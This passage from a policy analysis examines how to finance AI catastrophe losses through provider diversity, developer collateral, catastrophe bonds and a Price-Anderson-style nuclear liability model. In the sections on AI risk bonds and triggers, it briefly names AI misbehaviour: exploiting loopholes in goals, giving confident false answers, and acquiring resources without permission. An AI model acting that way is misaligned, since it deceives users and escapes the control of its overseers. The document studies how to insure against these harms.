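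A similar accident happened in November 2026, when a defective fix disabled many of Microsoft's network gateway servers. Most users of its Exchange Online email service lost access for nearly 24 hours, longer than the usual insurance waiting periods (Hinton, 2026, *Microsoft's Email Outage Outlasted Common Waiting Periods*). CyberCube still expected insured losses below $100 million, with an upper bound of $350 million (O'Hanlon, 2026, *Global Microsoft outage losses will be less than £75m*), but other estimates reached $700 million (Recamara, 2026, *Microsoft 365 outage loss estimates range from minimal to $700 million*). In both outages, a trusted supplier distributed its own mistake without being attacked, and a bad update to a widely used AI model could spread in the same way.

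### Diverse models

One remedy is to spread deployers across providers. Suppose the 1,000 deployers divide equally among several providers, and each provider has an independent 0.5 percent chance of a shock that hits all its customers.

| Providers | Chance of at least one shock a year | Fund for 99% of years | Fund for 99.9% of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | $12 million | $1 billion |
| 3 | 1.5% | $335 million | $340 million |
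| 5 | 2.5% | $204 million | $208 million |
| 10 | 4.9% | $106 million | $201 million |

At the 99.9 percent standard, moving from one provider to three cuts the fund by two-thirds. Going from five to ten saves little, because two shocks in the same year become likely enough that the fund must cover both. At the 99 percent standard, adding providers makes the fund larger, because shocks become smaller but frequent enough that the fund must cover them.

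The benefit of diversity disappears if a shock that hits all providers together has a probability above 0.1 percent a year. The 99.9 percent fund then returns to $1 billion, however many providers there are. Since 0.1 percent is a fifth of the shock probability in the example, diversity reduces the fund only if at least four-fifths of the danger is specific to individual providers.

No study has measured that fraction for serious failures. In Kohli's data, about one in six of an average judge's errors fell on items that all nine judges got wrong. That would be just low enough, but errors in judging sentences may be a poor guide to catastrophes.

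In direct tests, combining different models has reduced shared errors only modestly. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models judging whether claims were true, with the judgments read from the models' internal states. With one reading method, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method, that share rose slightly. This is because much of the overlap comes from each model's own error rate, which pairing with a model from another family doesn't necessarily improve.

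Programming tests also suggest that different models tend to fail together. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared code from twelve models on 224 problems and found that majority voting achieved less than half the gain expected if the models failed independently. No combination beat the best single model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a more encouraging experiment by Ron and colleagues, in which voting among three versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131.

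How people choose the models also matters. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, selected groups of five models by how differently they composed their answers to unrelated questions. Under majority vote, these groups gave about 10 percent fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. That helps, but an improvement of that size would not reduce a $1 billion problem to $340 million.

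### Limits on exposure to one provider

A fund can also limit how many of its members depend on the same provider. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* recommends that insurers spread their customers across service providers, industries and company sizes. If the fund of 1,000 deployers capped each provider at 20 percent of members, a single provider's shock could cost the fund at most $200 million, plus ordinary losses.

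The market is more concentrated than the cap allows. If three providers serve 80 percent of deployers, their customers can fill at most 60 percent of a capped fund. The other 40 percent must come from customers of smaller providers, who make up only 20 percent of deployers, so the fund can cover no more than half the market. Setting up several funds doesn't help, because they would compete for the same customers of small providers. The cap makes the fund safe, but the deployers left out still fail in a shock, and their victims have no fund to claim from.

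A cap also requires knowing what share of agents rely on the same models, cloud services or tools, but Trout and colleagues report that nobody systematically tracks this. A fund could limit each model provider to 20 percent and later discover that most of those providers rent computers from the same cloud company.

### Stakes that rise with market share

Taking the deployers' stakes in the example would do little to deter a faulty model update, because they can't prevent one. The developer can, which is a good reason to require collateral from the developer as well. A developer whose model serves 500 of the 1,000 deployers could cause a $500 million shock, and one that serves 50 could cause a $50 million shock. A developer stake of $1 million per deployer served would cover either shock in full.

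This proportional rule doesn't discourage concentration, because large and small developers post the same amount per customer. A rate that rises with market share would discourage it. Suppose the stake is $1 million per customer up to a 20 percent market share and $2 million per customer above it. A developer with half the market would post $800 million, while two developers with a quarter each would post $300 million each, or $600 million together.

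Nagaraj and Lee's analysis of deliberate attacks gives some support for the steeper rule. If an attack costs about the same however many agents it reaches, but the attacker's gain grows with that number, a popular model is a more attractive target. Doubling a developer's share could then raise both the size of a shock and its probability. But a large developer can spend more on security and may divide its customers among several models. A rule could allow for that division by counting each model's customers separately, provided that the models don't share the same flaws.

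Market share is also only a rough measure of potential harm. S&P Global cites an estimate that CrowdStrike had 20 percent of the cybersecurity market but worked with half of the Fortune 500, and notes that the outage also affected companies that were not direct users. A stake based on the 20 percent share would have missed much of that exposure. It would be better to base the stake on the number of agents that depend on a model, weighted by the money or equipment each controls, but someone would need to collect those figures.

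Cost may be a bigger obstacle than measurement. At 5 percent a year, a developer that locks up $1 million for each customer pays $50,000 a year per customer to cover a shock whose average cost is $5,000 per customer.

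## Catastrophe bonds

A developer that posts collateral for every customer has to lock up a lot of its own money. A catastrophe bond raises the money from outside investors, who lose it if a defined disaster occurs. Insurers have used these bonds since the 1990s, mainly for hurricanes and earthquakes, and two proposals from 2026 would adapt them to AI.

### Sponsor, investors and trust

The sponsor is the party that wants cover. It deals with investors through a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company that exists only to issue the bond. For example, an insurer might sponsor a bond to get $100 million of cover against Florida hurricanes for three years.

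1. The insurer signs a contract with the SPV, which promises to pay up to $100 million if a hurricane meets the trigger, the condition written into the bond.
2. The SPV sells $100 million of bonds and puts this money, the principal, in a trust that holds safe assets such as US Treasury bills.
3. The insurer pays the SPV a spread of, say, 6 percent, or $6 million a year. Investors receive the spread plus the interest that the trust earns, and the two together make up the coupon.
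4. If a hurricane meets the trigger, the trust pays the insurer, and investors lose that part of their principal.
5. If none does, investors get their principal back after three years.

The payout often rises with the loss, because the bond covers a layer. A bond for the insurer's losses between $1 billion and $1.1 billion would pay $50 million on a loss of $1.05 billion. As with any layer, the average payout is finite even if the underlying loss has an infinite mean.

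Because the money is already in the trust, the insurer doesn't have to worry about whether investors can pay. But every dollar of cover needs a dollar of principal, while an ordinary insurer can use the same capital to back many policies. Trout and colleagues say this is why catastrophe bonds are expensive, and put the bonds' share of the cyber insurance market at about 0.5 percent.

A bond also differs from a stake because investors lose their principal after a disaster, while the sponsor loses only the spread it has already paid. This hardly matters for hurricanes, because insurers can't cause them. But if the sponsor is an AI developer, the bond weakens its incentive to be careful, as liability insurance does, unless the spread depends on how safe the developer is.

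### Triggers and basis risk

Catastrophe bonds have three main kinds of trigger. The shares in the table are from the *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026) by Artemis, a news service for catastrophe bonds and other insurance-linked securities (ILS).

| Trigger | When the bond pays | Share of issuance, April–June 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indemnity | The sponsor's own losses pass a set amount | 81% | Slow to settle, and the sponsor has less reason to limit its losses |
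| Industry index | An independent estimate of the whole industry's losses passes a set amount | 15% | The sponsor's losses may differ from the industry's |
| Parametric | A measurement, such as wind speed or earthquake magnitude, passes a threshold | 3% | The measurement may be a poor guide to the damage |

Basis risk is the chance that the payout doesn't match the loss. Jamaica's parametric bond paid nothing after Hurricane Beryl in 2024, because the storm's air pressure didn't fall far enough. After Hurricane Melissa in 2025, it paid its full $150 million. Jamaica evidently still found this kind of cover useful, since it sponsored a new $200 million bond in May 2026.

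A bond's price may not reflect its basis risk. Suppose a sponsor has a 2 percent chance of a disaster each year, and the bond's parametric trigger goes off in 80 percent of disasters and, by mistake, in 0.4 percent of years without one. The chance of a payout is still about 2 percent, so investors would ask for roughly the same spread as with a perfect trigger. But the sponsor would receive nothing in a fifth of disasters, and about a fifth of payouts would come in years without a disaster.

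Indemnity triggers have little basis risk for the sponsor, which helps explain why they dominate. They would be harder to use for AI, because a developer's own loss from a catastrophe depends on what courts make it pay, and that could take years to settle.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of pandemic bonds and arranged another $105 million of cover through swaps, which are contracts that transfer the same risk without a bond. Both were meant to get money quickly to poor countries during an outbreak. The trigger combined the number of deaths, the number of countries affected, the outbreak's growth and the time since it began.

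The World Bank's pandemic bonds paid nothing for the Ebola outbreak that killed more than 2,200 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 2018 and 2020. The trigger also required at least 20 deaths in a second country, and only a few people died in Uganda. COVID-19 met the trigger, but the terms required a 12-week wait from the start of the outbreak. The World Bank announced a payout of about $196 million in April 2020, when more than 100,000 people had died worldwide.

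Critics objected that the conditions protected investors better than they protected the countries. The second-country rule was there to separate a pandemic from a local epidemic, and the growth rule was there to exclude outbreaks that were already fading. A looser trigger would also have cost more, and investors were already receiving 6.5 percentage points above the standard interbank rate on the safer bonds and 11.1 points on the riskier ones. But money that arrives after 12 weeks can't do much to contain an outbreak, and the World Bank dropped its plans for a second series.

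The bonds disappointed without anyone breaking their terms. Similarly, a developer and its investors could agree on a clear, measurable definition of an AI catastrophe that doesn't cover the one that happens.

### How investors set the price

The expected loss of a bond is the average share of its principal that investors lose each year. A 2 percent chance of losing everything gives an expected loss of 2 percent, and so does a 4 percent chance of losing half. The market usually expresses the price as a multiple of this figure:

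multiple = spread / expected loss

A bond with a 6 percent spread and a 2 percent expected loss has a multiple of 3. On average, its investors would earn 4 percent a year more than the safe interest rate, as payment for the risk of losing everything at once.

The catastrophe bond market passed $66 billion for the first time in November 2026, up from $61.3 billion at the end of 2025, according to *Cat bond issuance hits $20bn at fastest pace in 2026* (Evans, 2026). *Cat bond market breadth expands* (Evans, 2026) reports that most new bonds have an expected loss of 1 to 3 percent. Multiples have historically ranged from about 2 to 5, and AM Best's *Catastrophe Bond Market Growth Accelerates, As Loss Multipliers Compress* (2026) describes them as falling.

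Insured losses from natural catastrophes were $91 billion in the first nine months of 2026, the lowest since 2019 (Willard, 2026, *Global insured natural catastrophe losses reach $91bn in 9M’26, lowest since 2019*). The Atlantic hurricane season was the quietest since 1983 (Willard, 2026, *Cat bond issuance can reach $25bn in 2026*). Quiet years leave investors with more money to put into new bonds, and competition among them lowers the spread even if hurricanes are just as likely the next year.

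Investors want a higher multiple of expected loss when a risk is hard to model, partly because the expected loss could be far above the estimate. For malicious cyber incidents, Eling and colleagues' interval for the tail index runs from 0.63 to 1.17. If a deployer suffers one loss a year of at least $1 million, a bond that covers a thin layer just above $1 billion has an expected loss of 1.3 percent a year at the low end of that interval and 0.03 percent at the high end. A 6 percent spread could therefore be anywhere from 4.7 to nearly 200 times the expected loss, and an investor who doesn't know the tail index will want a spread high enough for the 1.3 percent case.

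Investors also can't easily diversify away errors in a model. If one firm's cyber model understates the risk, every bond priced with it pays investors too little, and a fund that holds ten of them is underpaid on all ten. Investors also worry that a sponsor is buying cover because it knows something they don't. Even for familiar disasters, they charge more to sponsors they don't know. Artemis cites data from the first half of 2026 in which first-time sponsors paid a 38 percent higher multiple on average, because they lacked a track record.

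### Cyber bonds

Among the risks that catastrophe bonds already cover, cyberattacks and software failures are the closest to AI. In 2023 the insurer Axis sold a two-year bond covering cyber events that strike many companies at once. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that the bond paid 9.75 percentage points above the return on a Treasury money market fund and that investors wanted to buy more than Axis offered. *How important is liquidity to accessing ILS capital* reports nine cyber deals in 2023 and 2024.

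Most of the large deals use Rule 144A, a US rule that lets big institutions resell privately placed securities to one another. Outstanding 144A cyber bonds grew from $785 million at the end of 2024 to $1.235 billion a year later, according to AM Best figures published by Artemis. The later total is about 2 percent of all catastrophe bonds.

The growth came from sponsors that had already used the market. Artemis reported that S&P counted three public cyber bonds in 2025, all renewals, and thought Axis and Swiss Re were unlikely to renew theirs. No new 144A cyber bond appeared in 2026 up to September. The only cyber bond of any kind in that period was a renewal by the reinsurer Hannover Re, with a parametric trigger based on cloud outages.

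Brittany Baker of CyberCube, interviewed in Artemis' *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (2026), said that investors wanted more cyber bonds than sponsors were offering. Ordinary reinsurance had become cheap, so insurers had less need for bonds. This is mildly encouraging for AI bonds, because developers have no cheap reinsurance for AI catastrophes. But GARP, an association of risk professionals, quotes a market participant who says cyber bonds are still at the proof-of-concept stage and investors are waiting for the early deals to run their full term.

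The cover is also narrow. The Geneva Association (2024), an insurance research body, found that investors generally want only rare and extreme cyber risks. Willard (2026) reports in *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence* that the investment manager Man Group expects existing bonds to hold up well against AI-assisted attacks, because they cover single events above a high threshold. That per-event threshold should worry sponsors. If a bond starts to pay at $500 million per event, twenty attacks that cost $50 million each bring no payout, even though they total $1 billion.

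Chubb has sold a bond that adds up losses over a year, which would deal with this problem. Artemis reported that its multiple was among the lowest of any cyber bond so far, so investors may be more flexible than the usual terms suggest.

### Terrorism bonds

Terrorism resembles AI misuse in that people choose when and where to cause the harm, so past frequency is a weak guide to future frequency. Pool Re, a state-backed British reinsurer, sold a £75 million terrorism bond in 2019 that covered chemical, biological and cyber attacks and paid 5.9 percent interest, according to Insurance Journal's *U.K.’s Pool Re Sells Terrorism Risk Catastrophe Bond* (2019). Pool Re has since sold more, and a French terrorism pool has sold one.

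In 2026 the insurer AXA XL became the first sponsor to cover US terrorism directly with a catastrophe bond. Artemis' *AXA XL’s new catastrophe bond* reports that the $67.5 million deal has a spread of 6 percent, 2.8 times the expected loss of 2.16 percent. The same $67.5 million also covers US hurricanes, and the expected loss is for both risks combined, so these figures can't be used to work out what investors charged for terrorism alone. The multiple seems low for a risk that is so hard to model, but it doesn't show that they charged little for that risk. A hurricane could also use up the money before an attack.

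The terrorism trigger depends on the industry's total loss, and the loss counts only if the US government certifies the event as an act of terrorism under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. The government did not certify the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. The act is due to expire in 2027, while the bond runs until June 2028. When Artemis described the deal, the House of Representatives had passed an extension to 2034, but it needed further approval. An AI bond could use a similar official finding to settle whether an AI system caused a disaster, but the disaster's victims would then depend on an official's willingness to make that finding.

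### Reti and Weil's AI catastrophe bonds

Reti and Weil proposed catastrophe bonds for AI developers in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, January 2026). The developer would sponsor the bond, which would cover large-scale disasters such as an AI-run cyberattack that severely damages the power grid. A regulator could make this cover a condition of a developer's licence.

Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge tied to a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of its safety practices. The index doesn't exist yet, but Reti and Weil think an industry consortium or standards body could build it from the work of evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. To sell bonds, developers would have to disclose risk measurements and accept outside audits, which Reti and Weil regard as a benefit.

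They estimate the price by assuming an expected loss of 2 percent a year and a risk multiple of 4 to 6, because the risk is new and poorly understood. The coupon, by which they mean the developer's own payment, is then

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the combined $50 million would support between about $350 million of cover, if the annual payment were 14% of the cover, and $500 million, if it were 10%.

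This calculation adds the multiple to the expected loss, but the market normally defines the multiple as the whole spread divided by the expected loss. By that definition, Reti and Weil's coupon has a multiple of 5 to 7, at or above the top of the historical range of 2 to 5 that they cite. The table shows how much cover $50 million a year would buy under each definition.

| Pricing assumption, with a 2% expected loss | Annual payment per dollar of cover | Cover for $50 million a year |
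|---|---|---|
| Expected loss plus 6 times expected loss | 14% | $357 million |
| Expected loss plus 4 times expected loss | 10% | $500 million |
| 6 times expected loss | 12% | $417 million |
| 4 times expected loss | 8% | $625 million |
| 2.8 times expected loss, as for AXA XL | 5.6% | $900 million |

The difference is small compared with the uncertainty about the 2 percent, which is an assumption. If the true expected loss were 4 percent, every amount in the last column would halve. The amounts are also small compared with the harm. A societal-scale loss starts at about $50 billion, so $500 million would cover at most 1 percent. Reti and Weil call their estimate a floor and think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, which would cover up to 10 percent.

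A wealthy developer might do better to post its own money. If locking up capital costs 5 percent a year, a $500 million stake costs $25 million a year plus $10 million for the average loss, or $35 million in total, compared with at least $50 million for the bond. The developer would also have far more to lose from a disaster. The bond becomes cheaper if locking up capital costs the developer more than about 8 percent a year, as it easily could for a fast-growing company.

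The surcharge is also a fairly weak incentive at this scale. On $100 million of cover, a rise from 10 to 14 percent would cost a developer $4 million a year. Reti and Weil note that leading developers spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance. A developer is unlikely to delay a profitable model to save $4 million, though the audits might influence its decision more than the surcharge.

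### AI risk bonds

Another 2026 proposal, for "AI risk bonds", applies the same basic structure to smaller and more immediate harms and sets aside the debate about existential risk.

| | AI catastrophe bonds (Reti and Weil) | AI risk bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Rare, large-scale disasters | Misbehaviour by current systems, such as exploiting a loophole in a goal or repeatedly giving confident false answers |
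| Who chooses the trigger | Sponsors and investors, by experiment | The developer, before the sale |
| How safety affects the price | A surcharge based on a shared index | Investors' reaction to ratings by accredited auditors |

The case for AI risk bonds includes a small economic model. An investor can put one dollar in a safe asset that returns r, or in a bond that returns R if nothing goes wrong and zero if the trigger is met. Write p for the probability that the investor gives to the trigger, and a for the investor's aversion to risk. The investor is indifferent when

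(1 − p) × (1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar)

With r = 1.04, a = 2 and p = 2 percent, R is about 1.117, so the bond must pay 7.7 percentage points more than the safe asset. If p rises to 4 percent, the gap rises to about 17 points. If p is above 12.5 percent, no return is high enough to attract the investor.

The proponents conclude that a developer pays less if it makes good outcomes more likely. They also conclude that it pays less if it discloses more, because investors who are more certain about the average outcome see less chance of a very bad one. The second result holds as long as the trigger is worse than the outcome investors expect.

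Both results make sense, but the formula exaggerates the price of the risk because it assumes the investor puts everything into a single bond. A real fund would hold a small amount of each bond. The more serious weakness is that p is a belief. A developer can lower it by becoming safer or just by seeming safer, and the formula rewards both equally. The proponents rely on auditors to tell the difference. They would assign auditors to developers by rotation, ban auditors from selling advice to the developers they audit, and have a board review some of the audit reports. They accept that auditors can't predict unpredictable behaviour and can only certify that a developer manages its risks well.

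### What would count as an AI catastrophe

Both proposals need a trigger that investors can price and that responds to real disasters. Reti and Weil acknowledge that court-awarded damages would be accurate but slow. A parametric trigger, such as an AI system gaining access to resources above some threshold without permission, would be fast but might not correspond to any real harm. They suggest combining the two: the money would move into escrow when the parametric trigger is met, and a court would later decide whether to release it. This would secure the money early, but victims would still have to wait for the court.

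An industry-wide trigger avoids arguments about which developer was responsible, but it weakens each developer's incentive to reduce its own risk. If five equally risky developers share a bond, one that halves its risk lowers the shared premium by 10 percent, and four-fifths of that saving goes to its competitors. Reti and Weil reply that premiums tied to each developer's safety score would partly correct this.

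The proponents of AI risk bonds argue that any official list of triggers would soon be out of date, so developers should write their own. They expect investors to demand a higher yield for vague or overly narrow definitions. Vague definitions could plausibly have that effect, since investors can't tell what they might lose, but in the proponents' own model a narrow trigger lowers the yield because it makes a payout less likely. A bond that paid only if a court found that an AI system had killed more than 10,000 people would be cheap for the developer and attractive to investors, but nearly useless to most victims. A regulator that required developers to hold bonds would therefore have to specify the trigger as well as the amount.

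### Losses that coincide with falling AI shares

Catastrophe bonds appeal to investors partly because hurricanes have little effect on the stock market. An AI disaster, however, would probably make AI shares fall sharply, and Trout and colleagues report that the top AI companies account for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since the launch of ChatGPT. Investors in an AI catastrophe bond would therefore lose their principal just when their other investments had lost value.

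This could raise the price considerably. Suppose an investor values an extra dollar three times as much after a crash as before it. That investor would need a spread of about 6 percent, instead of 2 percent, to break even on a small holding of a bond with a 2 percent expected loss.

Reti and Weil reply that investors could hedge by betting against technology shares. If AI shares would fall 40 percent in a disaster, an investor needs to bet $250 against them to offset the loss of a $100 bond. But if the shares rise 10 percent instead, the bet loses $25, about twice the bond's annual coupon. Options would limit that loss, but they cost money every year.

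The objection is about the cover's price, not its reliability. The trust holds the principal in safe assets, so a crash in AI shares wouldn't reduce what it can pay. This makes a bond much more reliable than a stake that a developer posts in its own shares.

### Developers who know more than investors

Suppose one developer's bond has an expected loss of 1 percent and another's has 5 percent, but investors can't tell which is which. At three times the average expected loss, they would charge both 9 percent. The safer developer would then pay nine times its own expected loss and might well go without cover. If it did, investors would know that only the riskier developer was left and would charge 15 percent. Compulsory cover would keep the safer developer in the market, but that developer would still overpay.

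The risk can also change after investors buy the bond. A developer could release a far more dangerous model a month after investors have committed their money for three years, whereas an insurer with a hurricane bond cannot influence the weather. Reti and Weil's floating surcharge would help if the index reacted quickly, but investors would still be bound to a risk they had not agreed to.

The proponents of both designs answer with audits and disclosure. That is the right answer, but the bond then depends on the work it was supposed to make easier. Trout and colleagues likewise argue that catastrophe bonds can't replace standards, underwriting and audits, because issuing one first requires a costly risk assessment.

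### Whether the price reveals the risk

A bond's spread is the product of two unknowns, the expected loss and a multiple, so it is difficult to infer from bond prices how dangerous investors think AI is, as supporters hope to do. A 12 percent spread could mean an expected loss of 2 percent and a multiple of 6, or an expected loss of 6 percent and a multiple of 2. The multiple depends on how much money investors have available, how familiar they are with the sponsor and how closely the losses follow the stock market.

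Reti and Weil add that a bond's failure to sell would suggest that the risk is higher than developers or regulators had assumed. Investors could also refuse a bond because its trigger is vague or because they already own too many AI shares. The absence of new 144A cyber bonds in 2026 was due more to cheap reinsurance than to the danger of cyberattacks.

Comparing developers' bonds would be more useful than looking at the price of any one bond. If two developers sold bonds with the same trigger, size and term, one might pay 14 percent and the other 10 percent. The general level of multiples would affect both in much the same way, so the gap would mostly reflect what investors thought of the two companies. This comparison would require standard terms, which is another reason not to let developers write their own triggers.

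Even then, the price would reflect only the chance of reaching the trigger and how much of the principal investors would lose. If a $1 billion disaster wipes out the principal, a $1 trillion disaster costs them no more. Investors also have no reason to charge for the risk of extinction, since nobody would be left to bear the loss. Reti and Weil expect the incentives in their bonds to reduce extinction-level risks too, but they would do so only where the precautions that lower the coupon also prevent the worst outcomes.

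## Nuclear liability caps and the Price-Anderson Act

Reti and Weil's bonds might raise $500 million for an AI catastrophe. The owners of US nuclear reactors have about $16 billion of cover for a single accident, but they have set almost none of it aside because they owe most of it only after an accident. This arrangement is based on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which also caps what the industry must pay. Several writers on AI policy see it as a model for AI developers.

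### The problem in 1957

In the 1950s the US government wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations, but an accident could lead to claims larger than any company's assets. Insurers formed pools to share the risk of each policy, but could still offer only $60 million of cover. According to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Congress wanted victims to have money to claim and wanted to stop the threat of enormous claims from keeping private companies out. It therefore added a $500 million government guarantee to the insurance and capped total liability at $560 million, the sum of the two.

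In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's guarantee with money from the industry. Each reactor owner had to contribute after an accident at any large reactor, and the guarantee shrank as these contributions grew. When the 80th large reactor received its licence in 1982, the owners' contributions of $5 million per reactor plus $160 million of insurance reached $560 million, and the guarantee for large reactors ended. The liability cap has since risen with the industry's cover.

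Congress originally expected the Act to last ten years. It most recently extended the Act in 2024, by 40 years, to 31 December 2065. The end date affects only new reactors, because those already covered stay covered for as long as they operate.

### The layers today

The amounts below come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (July 2025) and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

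| Layer | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $500 million per site | A pool of insurers, American Nuclear Insurers |
| Retrospective premiums | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion from 95 reactors | The owners of all large reactors, in equal shares |
| Surcharge of up to 5 percent | Up to about $7.9 million per reactor, or $750 million | The same owners, if a court finds that claims may exceed the first two layers |
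| Losses above about $16.3 billion | No fixed amount | Whoever Congress chooses |

The 95 reactors include one that has closed but remains in the pool. The first-layer premium for a single-reactor site averages about $1.1 million a year.

The law requires plant owners to carry as much liability insurance as they can buy on reasonable terms, and this first layer is set at $500 million. The Union of Concerned Scientists points out that owners can buy far more insurance for damage to their own plants. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of that insurance at each site, so insurers could probably provide more than $500 million for liability.

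If damages exceed the cap, the President must send Congress a compensation plan, and the Act commits Congress to do what it finds necessary to compensate the public fully. Congress may raise the money by taxing reactor owners. Victims could therefore receive more than the cap provides, but only if Congress votes for it.

### A promise to pay after the accident

Retrospective premiums are cheap because reactor owners keep their money until one of them has an accident. Setting aside the full $15 billion in advance, at 5 percent a year, would cost $750 million annually, or $7.9 million per reactor, about seven times the premium for the first layer.

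But the money would arrive slowly. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so paying the full $158 million takes more than six years, and the whole industry provides only about $2.3 billion a year. The Act, in OpenJurist's *Indemnification and limitation of liability*, lets the NRC ask Congress for an advance, which later premiums repay with interest. The NRC can also guarantee the premiums of an owner that can't pay. In return, it can take a claim on the reactor and its revenue and require the owner to agree to lose its licence automatically.

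These powers make the promise fairly reliable, because a reactor can't move abroad, earns money for decades, and is worthless without a licence. But one accident could hurt every owner at once. Japan shut down all its reactors within 14 months of the Fukushima accident, and a similar shutdown in the US would cut the owners' income just as their premiums fell due. Nobody knows how well the second layer would work, because no US accident has used up the first.

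Sharing the cost of an accident also gives owners a reason to monitor one another, though a weak one for each owner alone. If better inspections cut the yearly chance of a $15 billion accident at another owner's plant by 1 in 10,000, the owner of one reactor would save about $16,000 a year on average, while the industry as a whole would save $1.5 million. Owners therefore have reason to pay for inspections jointly.

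Nuclear plant owners monitor one another's safety through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. Owners must join it to get cover from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by its members. The institute once got a utility's two top executives dismissed by showing the utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that its warnings had gone unheeded (Trout 2024, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*). Trout also credits peer pressure, the industry's shared reputation and the threat of regulation, so it is hard to tell how much the retrospective premiums contribute.

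### Making one party liable

Reactor owners must accept all liability for nuclear damage to the public, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. Lawyers call this channelling. Victims know whom to sue, and suppliers don't each need their own nuclear insurance. After a severe release of radiation, owners must also waive most legal defences.

Channelling liability helps only if everyone trusts it. *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (nuclear-news, 2026), a repost of a Financial Times report, describes Japanese lenders who feared they might be liable for a meltdown at reactors they were due to finance in Tennessee and Alabama. US officials had assured them verbally that they would not be, but putting that assurance into legal terms could take months or years. A new law for AI would probably raise more such doubts than the Price-Anderson Act,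 which is nearly 70 years old.

The US Supreme Court upheld the cap in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). People who lived near planned reactors had argued that a $560 million limit took away their right to full compensation. The Court held that Congress could reasonably use a cap to encourage private nuclear power. It also found that an assured fund, together with Congress's commitment to act if damages exceeded the cap, was a fair substitute for the ordinary right to sue. A cap for AI developers that came without an assured fund would be harder to defend on these grounds.

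### Claims and the frequency of accidents

The largest test so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and later reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. The total was about $71 million, with $42 million in compensation and $29 million in expenses, well within the first layer of $140 million. From 1957 to 2018, insurers paid about $522 million for 243 alleged incidents.

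This record is weak evidence about the risk of a very large accident, and insurers had even less evidence when they first set their prices. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, argues that they estimated the risk remarkably well. By the 1970s they put the frequency of serious incidents at about one in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), compared with one in 20,000 in the latest government report at the time. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, takes the insurers' figure from a 1981 study of their premiums and the government's from the Rasmussen Report.

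The insurers' figure looks less accurate against the worldwide record. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five accidents with damage to the reactor core in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, or one in 2,000 to 5,000. The insurers' figure was therefore about 5 to 12 times too high and the government's 4 to 10 times too low. Trout's comparison favours the insurers more if "serious incident" includes events short of core damage. Premiums also cover small claims and expenses, so a frequency inferred from them is probably higher than insurers expected.

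The insurers' error was safer than relying on the one-in-20,000 figure, which would have led them to charge too little. Official safety studies have underestimated the risk more than once. According to the 2012 paper, accidents costing over $1 billion were about 100 times as common as such studies implied.

Arceneaux and colleagues put the chance of core damage at 5 percent over ten years. If that refers to the whole US fleet, as seems likely, it equals about one core-damage event per 19,000 reactor-years, close to the Rasmussen figure. Modern US reactors may be that safe, but the fleet would need about 200 years to accumulate 19,000 reactor-years.

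### How much the cap is worth

A liability cap is an implicit subsidy because it saves reactor owners the cost of insuring against losses above the cap. *Determining the Price of Price-Anderson* (Heyes 2002) found only two academic estimates of the subsidy's size, one of which Heyes co-wrote. The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* (2008) used a different method.

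| Estimate | Subsidy per reactor-year | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell, 1990 | Up to $33 million | Extrapolates from the premiums for the first layer |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes, 1998 | About a tenth of that | The same, after correcting a misreading of the insurance terms |
| Congressional Budget Office, 2008 | About $600,000 | Multiplies estimated damage by its estimated probability |

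Grist also quotes a figure of about $30 million from the US Energy Information Administration, in 1991 dollars.

None of these is reliable. Heyes admits that the first two assume someone at an insurance company knows the true risk and has priced it correctly, and no such person exists. The Congressional Budget Office describes an accident that would cause $500 billion of damage and happen three times in 100 million years. The expected damage is then $15,000 a year, but the office's answer is $600,000, which its published figures don't explain.

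The frequency of accidents could account for much of the disagreement. Suppose each serious accident costs between $1 billion and $500 billion. With a tail index of 0.7, which is within the range researchers have estimated for nuclear accidents, costs above a $16 billion cap average about $14 billion per accident. With a tail index of 1.5, they average about $0.4 billion.

| Frequency of serious accidents | Value of the cap per reactor-year, α = 0.7 | Value of the cap per reactor-year, α = 1.5 |
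|---|---|---|
| 1 in 400 reactor-years | $35 million | $1 million |
| 1 in 3,000 | $4.6 million | $140,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 | $690,000 | $21,000 |

The α = 0.7 column happens to span almost the same range as the published estimates. A regulator that capped AI developers' liability would know even less about how much the cap was worth to them.

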